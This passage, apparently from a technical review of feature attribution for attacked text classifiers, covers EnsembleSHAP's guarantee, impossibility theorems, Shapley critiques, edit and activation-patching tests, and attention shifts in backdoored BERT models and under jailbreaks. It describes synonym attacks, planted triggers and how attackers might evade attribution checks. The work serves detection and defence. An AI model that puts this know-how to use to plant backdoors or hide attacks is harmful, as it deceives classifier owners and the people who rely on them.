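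EnsembleSHAP scores the words with the votes that the classifier has already collected. If $z$ is a random selection of words, $h(z)$ is the base classifier's answer and $\hat y$ is the winning class, the score of word $i$ is

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{k}\Pr\big(i \in z \text{ and } h(z)=\hat y\big) = \frac{1}{d}\Pr\big(h(z)=\hat y \,\big|\, i \in z\big)$$

When a copy votes for the winner, the first version gives equal credit to each of the $k$ words in that copy. For each word, the second version takes the winner's share of the votes from copies that keep that word and divides it by the number of words.

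Suppose a negative review has 20 words, each copy keeps four, and 60% of the votes are negative. If 90% of the copies containing "dreadful" yield negative votes, the word's score is 0.9/20 = 0.045. The 20 scores add up to 0.6, the winning class's share of the votes, so they average 0.03. A word with no effect also scores about 0.03 instead of zero, so one should compare the scores with each other rather than read them as separate contributions.

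Wang and Jia prove that EnsembleSHAP ranks the words in the same order as exact Shapley values for the winning label's share of the vote, assuming a random guess whenever fewer than $k$ words remain. Estimating those Shapley values directly could take a million runs of the base classifier, because each of perhaps 1,000 partial texts needs 1,000 votes. EnsembleSHAP adds only 0.02 to 0.03 seconds to the voting time.

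The guarantee depends on what an attacker has to do to change the winner. Only copies that keep an altered word can change their votes, so every vote that switches to the new class raises the new-class score of at least one altered word. If the old class led by $\Delta$, the scores of the altered words $A$ for the new class must rise in total by at least

$$\sum_{i \in A} (\alpha'_i - \alpha_i) \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta}{2k}$$

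An unaltered word gains only from copies that it shares with an altered one.

In the 20-word review, negative leads by 60% to 40%, so an attacker who alters one word must switch at least 10% of the votes. That word is in 20% of the copies, so the positive share of its votes must rise by at least 50 points. Any other word shares about 16% of its copies with the altered word, so its positive share can rise by at most 16 points. The altered word therefore gains at least 34 points on every other word. If the fifth-highest positive share was less than 34 points above the lowest before the attack, the altered word must be among the top five afterwards.

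The full theorem covers several altered words and gives the minimum number of them that must appear among the top-scoring words. The guarantee is stronger when the original class had a large lead, when the words had similar scores for the new class, and when each copy keeps a smaller share of the text. It gets weaker as the attacker alters more words, because the necessary gain can then be spread among them.

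### How often it finds the altered words

Wang and Jia attacked the voting classifier with TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms, and compared the altered words with the ten highest-scoring words in each misclassified text. Each table cell gives the share of altered words that were in the top ten, then the share of the top ten that were altered.

| Dataset | Words altered, on average | Shapley values | LIME | EnsembleSHAP |
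|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.5 | 86%, 24% | 57%, 15% | 84%, 23% |
| AG News | 11.0 | 52%, 43% | 26%, 25% | 53%, 44% |
| IMDb | 14.3 | 24%, 25% | 6%, 7% | 29%, 34% |

Ordinary Shapley values did about as well on SST-2 and AG News. The SST-2 figures are also less impressive than they look, because the sentences have only about 21 words, and ten words chosen at random would include nearly half of the altered ones. LIME did barely better than random choice. On IMDb, no method could find every altered word in the top ten, because more than ten words were usually altered.

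Wang and Jia also tested classifiers with a planted trigger, the token "cf", which they inserted three times into each text. EnsembleSHAP put at least 93% of the triggers in the top ten on every dataset. Shapley values did nearly as well on SST-2 and AG News (99% and 94%) but much worse on IMDb (61%).

The comparison isn't quite fair to the older methods. To save computation, Wang and Jia used Shapley values and LIME to explain the base classifier, although the error was in the vote. They also limited each method to 1,000 runs. For a 200-word review, that allows only about five random orders of the words, so sampling error may explain part of the gap on IMDb.

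### Limits of the guarantee

The certificate depends on the votes for the *clean* text, so an owner can calculate how well protected a known text is but can't certify a new text that may already contain edits. The proof also assumes that the attack leaves the number of words unchanged, so as stated it covers substitutions but not the inserted triggers.

The number of altered words is a more practical problem. Wang and Jia examined how various settings affect the guarantee for text with one to three altered words, but TextFooler altered an average of 11 to 14 words in the longer texts. The high rates in the table are measurements, not guaranteed minimums, and TextFooler doesn't try to keep the attributions normal. An attacker who tried to do so might succeed more often than these figures suggest wherever the guarantee is weak.

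The method also requires switching to a voting classifier, which must be run many times per text and can be less accurate. Wang and Jia's voting classifier correctly classified 79% of 200 sampled SST-2 sentences, while Wang and colleagues' ordinary BERT classifier scored 92.7% on the dataset's validation sentences. Masking more words strengthens the guarantee but makes the vote less sensitive to any one word, so when 90% of words were masked, removing the highest-scoring words changed the answer less often.

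The guarantee applies only if an attack has already changed the classifier's answer. Even an unaltered text has ten highest-scoring words, so a high score is a reason to check a word but not evidence that somebody altered it.

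## What can no attribution score prove?

Even exact attributions from a classifier nobody has tampered with can leave open how it would respond if a word changed, because they reduce a complicated function to one number per token. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For any two kinds of behaviour near an input that a user wants to tell apart, there are two models that differ in exactly that respect but give the feature the same score.

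### The theorem

The theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

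Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's question as a hypothesis test. Suppose a user wants to know whether slightly increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. The user sees only the attributions and applies a rule, which may be randomized, to answer "raise" or "lower". Specificity is the probability of answering "raise" when that is correct, and sensitivity is the probability of answering "lower" when that is correct. Each is calculated for the model on which the user's rule does worst.

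A user who ignores the scores and always answers "lower" has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for each. For any complete and linear method, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

so no rule for reading the scores has a better worst case than guessing.

Even for a model with one feature, a complete attribution score cannot show whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare the functions $x$ and $3x - 2x^2$. Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method, whose scores sum to the change in output, must give the feature a score of 1 in both cases. But the second function peaks at $x = 0.75$ and is falling at the input. A user who sees only the score must answer "lower" with the same probability $p$ for both functions.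 The user is then right with probability $1-p$ for the first function and $p$ for the second. These add up to 1, so they cannot both exceed 1/2.

Two more functions complete the picture.

| Function | Score at the input | Slope at the input |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 |
| $3x - 2x^2$ | 1 | −1 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\max(x, 1-x)$ | 0 | 1 |

The third function doesn't respond to small changes to the input, although its score is as high as the others'. The fourth equals $x$ everywhere above 0.5, but its score is 0.

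The general proof works the same way. Linearity lets Bilodeau and colleagues use models that depend on only one feature, and completeness then makes that feature's score equal to the output minus the average output over the baseline. They set the model's behaviour near the input as they want it, then change the function elsewhere to give the score any value they choose.

This result requires two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Moderately sized ReLU networks can do this. Linear models can't, and their attribution scores do show how they behave.

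### Inferring reliance from a Shapley value

For a text, we can let 0 stand for a placeholder's embedding and 1 for the actual word's. The score of 1 then exactly measures the effect of replacing the word with the placeholder, which lowers the output by 1. We can't infer from it what a synonym would do, and many attackers use synonyms.

When a text has several tokens, a token's Shapley value may not even equal the effect of removing that token. The table shows two hypothetical classifiers scoring a text with two tokens, "superb" and "acting".

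| Words present | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| "superb" | 1 | 2 |
| "acting" | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Classifiers A and B both give the full text a score of 1, and in both, "superb" has a Shapley value of 1 and "acting" has a value of 0. In A, removing "superb" lowers the score from 1 to 0, and removing "acting" doesn't change it. In B, removing "superb" doesn't change the score, and removing "acting" raises it from 1 to 2. An analyst who knows only the Shapley values can't tell which classifier produced them, or which word the score depends on.

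The theorem is about continuous features, so it doesn't cover this example. Similarly, though, effects in partial texts can offset any difference in the full text. Equal Shapley values before and after an attack therefore don't prove that the classifier's reliance stayed the same.

### Why the gradient escapes

The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it can be used to tell perfectly whether a sufficiently small change in a feature can noticeably change the output. In the one-feature examples, the gradients are the slopes in the table, and each correctly gives the output's rate of change at the input.

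The "sufficiently small" condition is a severe limit, because how small the change must be depends on the model, and replacing a word usually moves its embedding much further. The gradient norm is even less informative than the gradient. At $x = 1$, it can't distinguish $x$ from $3x - 2x^2$, because their slopes are $1$ and $-1$.

### How far the worst case matters

The theorem shows only that no rule works for all models in a rich class. A rule could still work for most models people actually use, since nobody chooses a trained classifier to defeat the analyst. The theorem also assumes that the user knows only the model's class and attributions, whereas a classifier's owner can run it on other texts.

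Bilodeau and colleagues tried to show that the problem also arises outside contrived cases. For the simple functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculated that the score and the slope at $x = 1$ have different signs between 25% and 50% of the time. But this rate depends on the baseline's mean, which their stated conditions don't fix. For $n = 2$ and a mean square of 0.75, the signs disagree about 31% of the time if the mean is 0 but only about 10% if it is 0.8. Reading the score's sign is therefore much better than always guessing that the slope is negative when the mean is 0.8, but no better when the mean is 0, because the score is then almost always negative.

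Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained ten small networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, then varied one feature by up to 10% of its range in each direction. They tested whether the scores could be used to tell if raising the feature was better than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the images.

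These results carry over to text only in part. The image tasks concerned single pixels, while SHAP scored blocks of pixels. All the tasks concerned modest changes to a feature, which suits local methods, not the removal or replacement of a word. A planted-shortcut test is closer to what an analyst of attacked text needs, and some of the same methods do well on it.

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the functions in some class that give the observed output on an input, then keep only those that also have the observed explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions are less able, as a group, to fit random labels than the set they started with. By this definition, gradients aren't informative about differentiable functions in general, and SHAP values aren't informative about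 decision trees of unlimited depth. In both cases, the remaining functions can still give almost any outputs on other inputs.

The same explanations become informative when the class of possible models is simpler. SHAP values are informative about trees of limited depth, and gradients about functions whose slopes are limited in size and can't change too quickly. A developer can also supply the missing information by guaranteeing a limit on how much the gradient can vary within a given distance of the input.

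Such a guarantee would make a gradient useful for word substitutions too. If the gradient can't change by more than $\beta$ per unit of distance, then replacing an embedding $x_i$ with $x_i + d$ changes the output by

$$g_i \cdot d \;\pm\; \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\,\|d\|^2$$

With a gradient of (3, 4) and a replacement that moves the embedding by (3, 4), the predicted rise is 25 and the error is at most $12.5\beta$, so the output is certain to rise if $\beta$ is below 2. For a large transformer, though, any provable limit would probably be far too loose to show whether the output rises.

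### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Another criticism compares Shapley values with logical rules. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features sufficient if keeping those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

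A word can be relevant even if removing it alone doesn't change the answer. If "brilliant" and "superb" are each enough for a positive answer, both are relevant, because each is a minimal sufficient set by itself.

One of their examples has four features, each either 1 or 0, which could stand for a word being present or absent. The classifier outputs 1 if the fourth word is present and exactly one of the first three is absent, and 0 otherwise. The text to explain contains all four words, so the output is 0.

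As long as the first three words stay, the output is 0 with or without the fourth. These three words are the only minimal set that guarantees this, because the output could become 1 if any of them can be removed. The fourth word is therefore irrelevant. But if we calculate Shapley values by treating missing words as equally likely to be present or absent, the fourth word gets 0.17 and each of the others gets −0.12, so the irrelevant word has the largest score in absolute terms. It still does if we treat missing words as absent, with 0.25 for the fourth word and about −0.08 for each of the others.

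The fourth word's score comes from partial texts. Adding that word changes the output from 0 to 1 when exactly one of the first three words is missing, but none of them is missing from the full text.

A relevant feature can also score zero. In another of their examples, the output copies the first feature when the third is 0 and the second feature when the third is 1. When all three are 1, the output is 1. Fixing the second and third features guarantees that output, but fixing either alone does not, so the third is relevant. Its Shapley value is still 0, because learning its value lowers the average output by 0.25 when only the first feature is known and raises it by 0.25 when only the second is known, and these effects cancel.

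Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for arbitrarily many features. Their proof doesn't show how common the cases are, because its lower bounds on the number of affected functions shrink toward zero as a share of all functions as features are added. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) counted the cases among all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. The table, calculated from their counts, gives the share of functions with at least one affected input, then the share of all inputs affected.

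| Case | Functions | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero value | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| The same, with both values of the same sign | 11.7% | 1.1% |
| A relevant feature has a value of zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranks first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The most serious cases are much rarer when counted by input. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained classifier, so the rate for text could be higher or lower.

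### What should count as relevant?

How strong this criticism is depends on whether one accepts its definition of relevance. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that there are several legitimate definitions, which answer different questions. A feature may matter because the model's output depends on it, because it carries information about the true answer, because predictions get worse without it, or because changing it in the world would change the outcome. The first of these can itself mean that the output depends on the feature somewhere in the input space, that it does so near one input, or that its slope with respect to the feature is non-zero at one input.

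The fourth word in the Boolean example does matter under the broadest of these definitions, because the classifier responds to it in other texts, so a non-zero score is correct. But someone diagnosing an attack usually asks about one text, and for that question Huang and Marques-Silva's argument is stronger. Removing any one of the first three words from the full text changes the classifier's answer, while removing the fourth does not.

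How to interpret the score's sign is also in dispute. The fourth word's value is positive although the output is 0, so an analyst looking for evidence *for* the prediction would rank it last. Marques-Silva and Huang reject this defence because the word plays no part in changing the prediction either. But in their own counts, most of the misrankings involve scores with opposite signs. Ranking by absolute value, as many studies of attacks do, makes an analyst more vulnerable to these misrankings.

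Whether a word is relevant also depends on whether the output is a logit or a class. A word may lower a classifier's logit lead from 7 to 3 without being needed in any rule that guarantees the class. The word would be logically irrelevant to the class, but it would help an analyst explain why a second edit was enough to flip the answer.

### Compared with what, and caused by what?

Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley value compares the output with an average the user may not care about. In their example, a score equals $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The average score is 0 and someone with $x = 1$ scores 2, so $x$ gets a Shapley value of 2. That person might conclude that increasing $x$ would raise the score, but 2 is already the maximum. The Shapley value correctly explains why the score is above average, but it doesn't show how to improve it.

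After an attack, the analyst wants to know why the classifier labels the altered review positive when it labeled the original negative. Ordinary Shapley values instead explain why the altered review's score differs from that of a masked or average text. Comparing the Shapley values for the two reviews doesn't fully solve this problem, because each value still averages over partial texts that neither the author nor the attacker wrote.

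Kumar and colleagues also question whether it makes sense to divide the output into shares when features act together. Suppose the output is the product of two independent features that both average 0, with values of 10 and 0.1. The output is 1, and each feature gets 0.5. Adding 0.1 to the second feature would raise the output by 1, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by only 0.01. The equal split is reasonable as a measure of what removing a feature would do, since setting either one to 0 makes the output 0, but it is misleading as a guide to which small change would matter more.

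Their objection about causality uses an example about beetles. At certain temperatures, either of two mutations is enough to make a species' wings grow longer. If a beetle has both, people tend to explain its long wings by the temperature, because it was necessary and neither mutation was. With a baseline where all three factors are absent, Shapley values give the temperature 2/3 and each mutation 1/6. They rank the necessary cause first, but they also credit the two mutations, even though removing either one alone would not change the wings.

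One proposed repair counts only the feature orderings in which causes come before their effects. Kumar and colleagues see its dependence on prior causal knowledge as a serious limitation. The repair would be hard to apply to text, where it's unclear in what sense one word of a review causes another. An analyst can avoid part of the problem, because finding out how a classifier responds to an edit doesn't require knowing why people write the words they do. Marginal Shapley values suit this purpose better than conditional ones, which can credit a feature that the model never uses, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes.

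### Other value functions

*The Explanation Game* (2025) traces the flaws in the Boolean examples solely to the choice of value function, which determines what a Shapley value averages. The proposed alternative gives a feature credit when adding it to a set makes the set sufficient for the prediction. If we give a set a value of 1 when it is sufficient and 0 when it isn't, the first three words of the four-word example get 1/3 each and the fourth gets 0.

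Two later papers, *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), also report scores that are zero if and only if a feature is irrelevant. So the Boolean examples refute the usual value functions but not Shapley's formula.

The repair is hard to compute. According to *Shapley Revisited* (2025), deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for very simple classes of classifier, so no score that respects relevance can be computed efficiently in general. Text adds a second difficulty, because a sufficient set of words must guarantee the class whatever words fill the other positions, including absurd ones. Changing a few words often flips a classifier's answer, so a sufficient set would probably have to contain most of the text. Nearly every word would then be relevant, and the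 scores would be little help in telling which ones mattered.

Choosing a better baseline is an easier remedy. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, shows that the upper bound on integrated gradients' error shrinks as the baseline gets closer to the true counterfactual, the input that would have led to the other answer. This result applies to models whose gradients change smoothly.

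In attack diagnosis, the clean text is an obvious choice of baseline. If the attacker changed one word, a complete method gives that word the whole change in output, but running the classifier on both texts would have shown the same thing. If the attacker changed several words, the scores divide the change among them, which can be useful. Unedited words get zero because they are the same in both texts, so this baseline can't show whether the classifier now relies on one of them.

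### Claims that survive

Some conclusions follow from exact Shapley values for any classifier, because a Shapley value is an average and so can't be larger than every number that went into it. The table assumes that missing tokens are replaced with a fixed placeholder and that, when two texts are compared, both have the same number of tokens.

| Observation | What it proves | What it doesn't prove |
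|---|---|---|
| A token's Shapley value is 2 | Adding the token raises the score by at least 2 in the full text or some partial text | Removing it from the full text would lower the score |
| A token's Shapley value is 0 | Its effects average out to zero | The classifier ignores it |
| An unedited word's Shapley value changes after an attack | Its effect has changed for at least one set of accompanying tokens | Its effect in the full text has changed |
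| A token's gradient norm is above 0 | Some tiny change to its embedding would change the output | Replacing the word would change the answer |
| A token's gradient norm is 0 | Tiny changes to its embedding have almost no effect | The classifier would give the same answer without the word |

The second row allows for effects that cancel out. Raskutti and colleagues know of no evidence that this is common in practice, so a score of zero is still some evidence that a token doesn't matter.

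Estimated scores don't always support even these conclusions. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), 47% of the inputs that SHAP marked as relevant had no connection to the network's hidden layer, so they couldn't have affected the output. Their exact Shapley values would have been zero with a fixed or marginal baseline, so approximation error probably caused the non-zero scores. Before relying on a non-zero estimate, an analyst needs to show that it is larger than the error.

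Claims about a type of classifier need more support than claims about one trained copy. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that retraining with a different random seed changed the feature with the highest SHAP value in 68% of 77 public datasets. When features carry overlapping information, equally good models can rely on different ones, so no ranking derived from a single model can be at once faithful to it, stable across retraining and free of ties. An analyst can still find out that one particular classifier relies on "online", but can't assume that the next version, trained on the same articles, will too.

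The impossibility results also do little to undermine attack detectors, since a detector can work even if the scores measure reliance poorly. Its accuracy on texts it hasn't seen is valid evidence of how well it will work on similar texts and attacks against the same classifier.

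## Which direct tests confirm that reliance moved?

An attribution shift is best treated as a hypothesis about how the classifier would respond to further edits. If "Tuesday" seems from the scores to have become decisive in an attacked review, replacing it should change the output much more there than in the clean review. An analyst who has both texts can test this by making the replacement in each. This is safer than relying on the scores, because the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues implies that identical scores can accompany different behaviour.

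### Edits to the text

Suppose the clean review is "A dreadful film I saw on Tuesday" and an attacker replaces "dreadful" with "dire". The table shows how far the negative class leads for two hypothetical classifiers, first with "Tuesday" and then with a neutral word in its place.

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3.0 | 0.6 |
| Clean, without "Tuesday" | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Attacked | −1.0 | −0.4 |
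| Attacked, without "Tuesday" | 1.5 | −0.5 |

In classifier A, "Tuesday" adds 0.1 to the lead in the clean review and subtracts 2.5 from it in the attacked one. The positive answer now depends on the word, so reliance has moved. Classifier B's answer flips too, but "Tuesday" adds 0.1 in both versions. The only change is that the synonym took 1.0 off a lead of 0.6, which was enough to flip the answer.

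The comparison takes four runs of the classifier and gives a single number:

$$\Delta_t = \big[L(x') - L(x'_{-t})\big] - \big[L(x) - L(x_{-t})\big]$$

Here $L$ is the lead, $x$ is the clean text, $x'$ is the attacked text, and the subscript $-t$ means that a neutral word replaces token $t$. The result is −2.6 for A and 0 for B. Rearranging the terms shows that the same number also measures how much the synonym's effect depends on "Tuesday". In A, "dire" lowers the lead by 4.0 when "Tuesday" is present and by only 1.4 when it isn't. So the test shows that the two words act together, but it can't attribute the change to one of them alone.

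For this test, as for saliency, the lead is a better measure than the probability. The analyst should also run the test on a few other unedited words, because almost any change affects a verdict as fragile as the one on the attacked "tough trash" review.

Restoring the original word is the most obvious test, but the analyst learns nothing new from it if the attacker made only one edit. With several edits, the analyst can undo each one separately and apply each one separately to the clean text. Both tests are necessary. If either of two edits is enough to flip the answer, undoing just one leaves the answer flipped, and the analyst might wrongly conclude that neither matters. Testing every combination of $m$ edits takes $2^m$ texts, which is eight for three edits and 1,024 for ten.

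A single neutral replacement word may also push the output, so it is better to try many, using the same list in both versions. If classifier A's lead on the attacked review is between 1.2 and 1.8 when "holiday", "television" or "Monday" replaces "Tuesday", the classifier is responding to "Tuesday" in particular. If "Monday" and "Friday" give a lead of about −1.0, as "Tuesday" does, it is responding to days of the week, and a repair aimed at one word would miss most of the problem.

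The edited position needs a different comparison because, if the attacker changed only that word, putting the same substitute in both versions produces identical texts. Trying other substitutes there can still show whether the new word is an outlier. If "awful", "terrible" and "lousy" all leave a lead of 2 or more and "dire" gives a lead of −1.0, the classifier is probably mishandling "dire".

How many substitutions are enough? For a model whose output can't change faster than a known rate $L_{\max}$, Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that tries $n$ random values of one feature. It never raises a false alarm, and it detects real sensitivity with probability

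$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L_{\max}\,\delta}\right)^n$$

where $\delta$ is how far the feature may move and $\varepsilon$ is the change in output that matters. With $L_{\max} = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five queries detect it 92% of the time. For ten features together, they calculate that a rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 queries, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

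Nobody knows a useful rate limit for a large text classifier, but its vocabulary is finite, so it is practical to test every possible replacement for one suspected word. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 tokens, and at the speed Yang and colleagues measured, trying all of them in one position would take about eight minutes per text. Testing combinations exhaustively is impractical, because trying every pair in two positions would take more than five months.

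Most of those 30,000 texts would be nonsense, so the results for plausible substitutes deserve more weight. Redundant words, like "brilliant" and "superb" in the earlier example, can also hide an effect, so after a negative result the analyst should test pairs of words before dropping the hypothesis. Matched random edits are as useful a control here as they are for attributions.

### Ablation and activation patching

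Editing the text can establish that reliance moved, but it doesn't show which parts of the network produce the new answer. To find those parts, researchers intervene on internal components, such as single neurons or attention heads. An attention head copies information between positions using its own set of attention weights, and the standard version of BERT has 144 heads.

Ablation switches a component off, usually by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many texts. If the answer changes, the network was using something the component supplied, but that could be information unrelated to the attack.

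Activation patching is more specific. The analyst runs the clean text and saves the internal states, then runs the attacked text while overwriting one state with its saved counterpart. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count letters, measures the result as the share of the clean output that the patch restores:

$$P = \frac{L_{\text{patched}} - L_{\text{attacked}}}{L_{\text{clean}} - L_{\text{attacked}}}$$

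For classifier A, the clean lead is 3.0 and the attacked lead is −1.0, a drop of 4.0. A patch that brings the lead to 2.0 restores $3/4$ of that drop. A fraction of zero means the patch had no effect, and a negative fraction means it moved the output further from the clean one.

The patch can also go the other way, from the attacked run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that copying a clean state into the attacked run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the old answer, while copying an attacked state into the clean run tests whether the clean state was necessary to maintain it. Patching in only one direction can miss components that matter. If the old answer needs two components working together, restoring only one doesn't bring it back, but corrupting either one breaks it. If either component is enough,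 corrupting only one doesn't break the answer, but restoring either one brings it back.

A successful patch is also easy to overinterpret, because a state late in the network already carries the results of the clean run's earlier computation. In a BERT classifier that reads its answer from one position in the final layer, patching that position restores the clean output completely, whatever the attack did. It is more informative to find the earliest or smallest state that restores most of the lead when patched.

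Patching works best when the two texts have the same number of tokens. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, cuts the saved states to the length of the other text and copies them position by position. When a typo adds tokens, the analyst has to align the words before patching, as when comparing attributions.

Even when the texts are aligned, patching may put the network in a state that no real text produces. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, warns that a clean state may be incompatible with the attacked context around it and recommends patching in unrelated states as a control. Zero ablation is worse in this respect because zero has no special meaning for most components.

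The computation is usually feasible. Patching each of 144 heads at each of 100 positions takes 14,400 runs, or about four minutes at the speed assumed above. Larger models take much longer, but Heimersheim and Nanda mention a faster approximation called attribution patching. It estimates the effects from gradients, so it again assumes that slopes stay constant over large changes. All these methods require the network's weights, whereas the tests on the text need only its outputs.

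### Components that compensate

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if others do the same job. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained a simple classifier to recognise AI-written text from 9,216 of BERT's internal values, and selected the 53 to 92 that seemed to matter most. Copying these values from AI-written texts into human-written ones flipped between 1.1% and 8.2% of the answers, depending on which model had written the AI texts. This was 10 to 16 times the rate for random sets of the same size. Yet replacing the selected values with their averages lowered accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six models, and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

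Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the selected numbers are sufficient to drive the answer but mostly not necessary. "Sufficient" is a strong word when more than 90% of the answers stayed the same, although a classifier that used only a stable core of these numbers was still 86.5% to 97.2% accurate. The evidence for redundancy is convincing because they changed the numbers after BERT had finished computing them. No later layer could compensate for the change, so the remaining numbers must already have carried the same information.

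In a full network, later components do respond when an earlier one changes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that knocking out one attention layer in a language model increased another layer's effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the compensation in that study was about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component still looked relevant but much less so. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of compensation in several models and described it as imperfect and noisy.

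Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler explanation. They studied how four language models judge whether statements are true, and varied the strength of the signal in one or two important neurons per model instead of just deleting it. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. These "counterweights" were already active in the intact model. Suppose a head adds 4 to the lead and a counterweight subtracts a quarter of whatever the head adds, so together they contribute 3. Switching off the head then lowers the lead by 3 instead of 4, although no backup has switched on.

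On this account, different kinds of ablation remove different amounts of the signal, and an analyst who tries only one can't tell how much it removed. Ahmad and colleagues didn't study attacked texts, but their method suggests that an analyst could move a component gradually from its clean value to its attacked value and check whether the output changes steadily or jumps.

### Attention in backdoored classifiers

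Attention weights can be read from a single run, but a change in them is also only a hypothesis about reliance. A weight shows how heavily a head weights a position, and the effect also depends on the value at that position. A weight of 0.9 on a value of 0 contributes nothing, while a weight of 0.1 on a value of 5 contributes 0.5. In later layers, a position also holds information from many other words, so attention to it does not necessarily show reliance on the word originally there.

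The clearest case of matching shifts comes from backdoored classifiers, which are trained to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs* (Lyu, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) shows one that labels a review beginning "Brilliant over-acting" as positive, but labels it negative when the trigger "entirely" is added in front. In some attention heads, most positions gave their largest weight to "brilliant" before the insertion and to "entirely" after it. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) illustrates the same shift in attribution with the same two words.

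The agreement between attention weight and attribution is weaker evidence than it looks. The attribution method multiplies each attention weight by an average gradient, so a larger weight on the trigger tends to raise the trigger's attribution. Token-level Shapley values would have been a more independent check.

Lyu and colleagues also pruned the heads whose focus had moved, blocking all information through them, and measured how many reviews with triggers the classifier then labelled correctly. The table gives their results for IMDb film reviews, grouped by what the heads originally focused on. The first two columns of figures are correlations, and the last is the result of this intervention.

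| Original focus | Backdoored models with a shift | Clean models with a shift | Accuracy gained by pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment words | 79% | 10% | 2.2 points |
| Punctuation and special markers | 86% | 1% | 22.3 points |
| Other words | 81% | 18% | 6.0 points |
| All three | – | – | 30.8 points |

Pruning the attention heads that shifted from "brilliant" to "entirely" hardly helped, although that shift is the most intuitive example. Pruning the heads that had focused on punctuation and special markers helped far more, perhaps because there were more of them. Pruning all the shifted heads gained 22 to 32 points across four datasets.

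Pruning the shifted heads raised accuracy on IMDb reviews containing the trigger from roughly 3% to 34%, since the trigger originally succeeded about 97% of the time. This is evidence that those heads help the trigger work, but most of the trigger's effect survived. General damage to the classifier could explain part of the gain, because pruning removed up to about 26 of 96 heads on average, and a two-class classifier damaged so badly that it guessed would label half of these reviews correctly. Pruning equally many unshifted heads would show how much of the gain comes from general damage.

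A later study, *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024), found attention heads dominated by the trigger in about 94% of 95 backdoored models and in none of 94 clean ones. This difference is useful for spotting backdoored models, even though it is a correlation. It is less informative about ordinary attacks, such as synonym edits, because they exploit classifiers that nobody has trained to respond to a trigger.

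### Attention under jailbreaks

Kadali and Papalexakis (*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, 2026) compared attention maps for ordinary prompts and jailbreaks in three language models. They averaged the attention weights over all heads and all prompts of each type, then subtracted one average from the other. The differences were consistent and confined to certain parts of the maps, which they interpreted as a targeted rerouting of attention.

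This evidence is correlational, and it is weaker than the backdoor comparison because the prompts weren't matched pairs. Jailbreaks often contain role-play and long instructions, so the maps could differ because of length or style. Kadali and Papalexakis say that a layer where the two types of prompt are easy to separate doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) treat differences in activation as associations until an intervention has a larger effect than the same intervention on random heads. They add that one sufficient pathway may not be the only one.

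Kadali and Papalexakis ran a separate intervention on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training. For each prompt, they skipped the layers whose states looked most like a jailbreak's. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, and 94 of 100 ordinary prompts still got acceptable replies. Skipping only the attention components stopped 61 jailbreaks, and 92 ordinary prompts still got acceptable replies.

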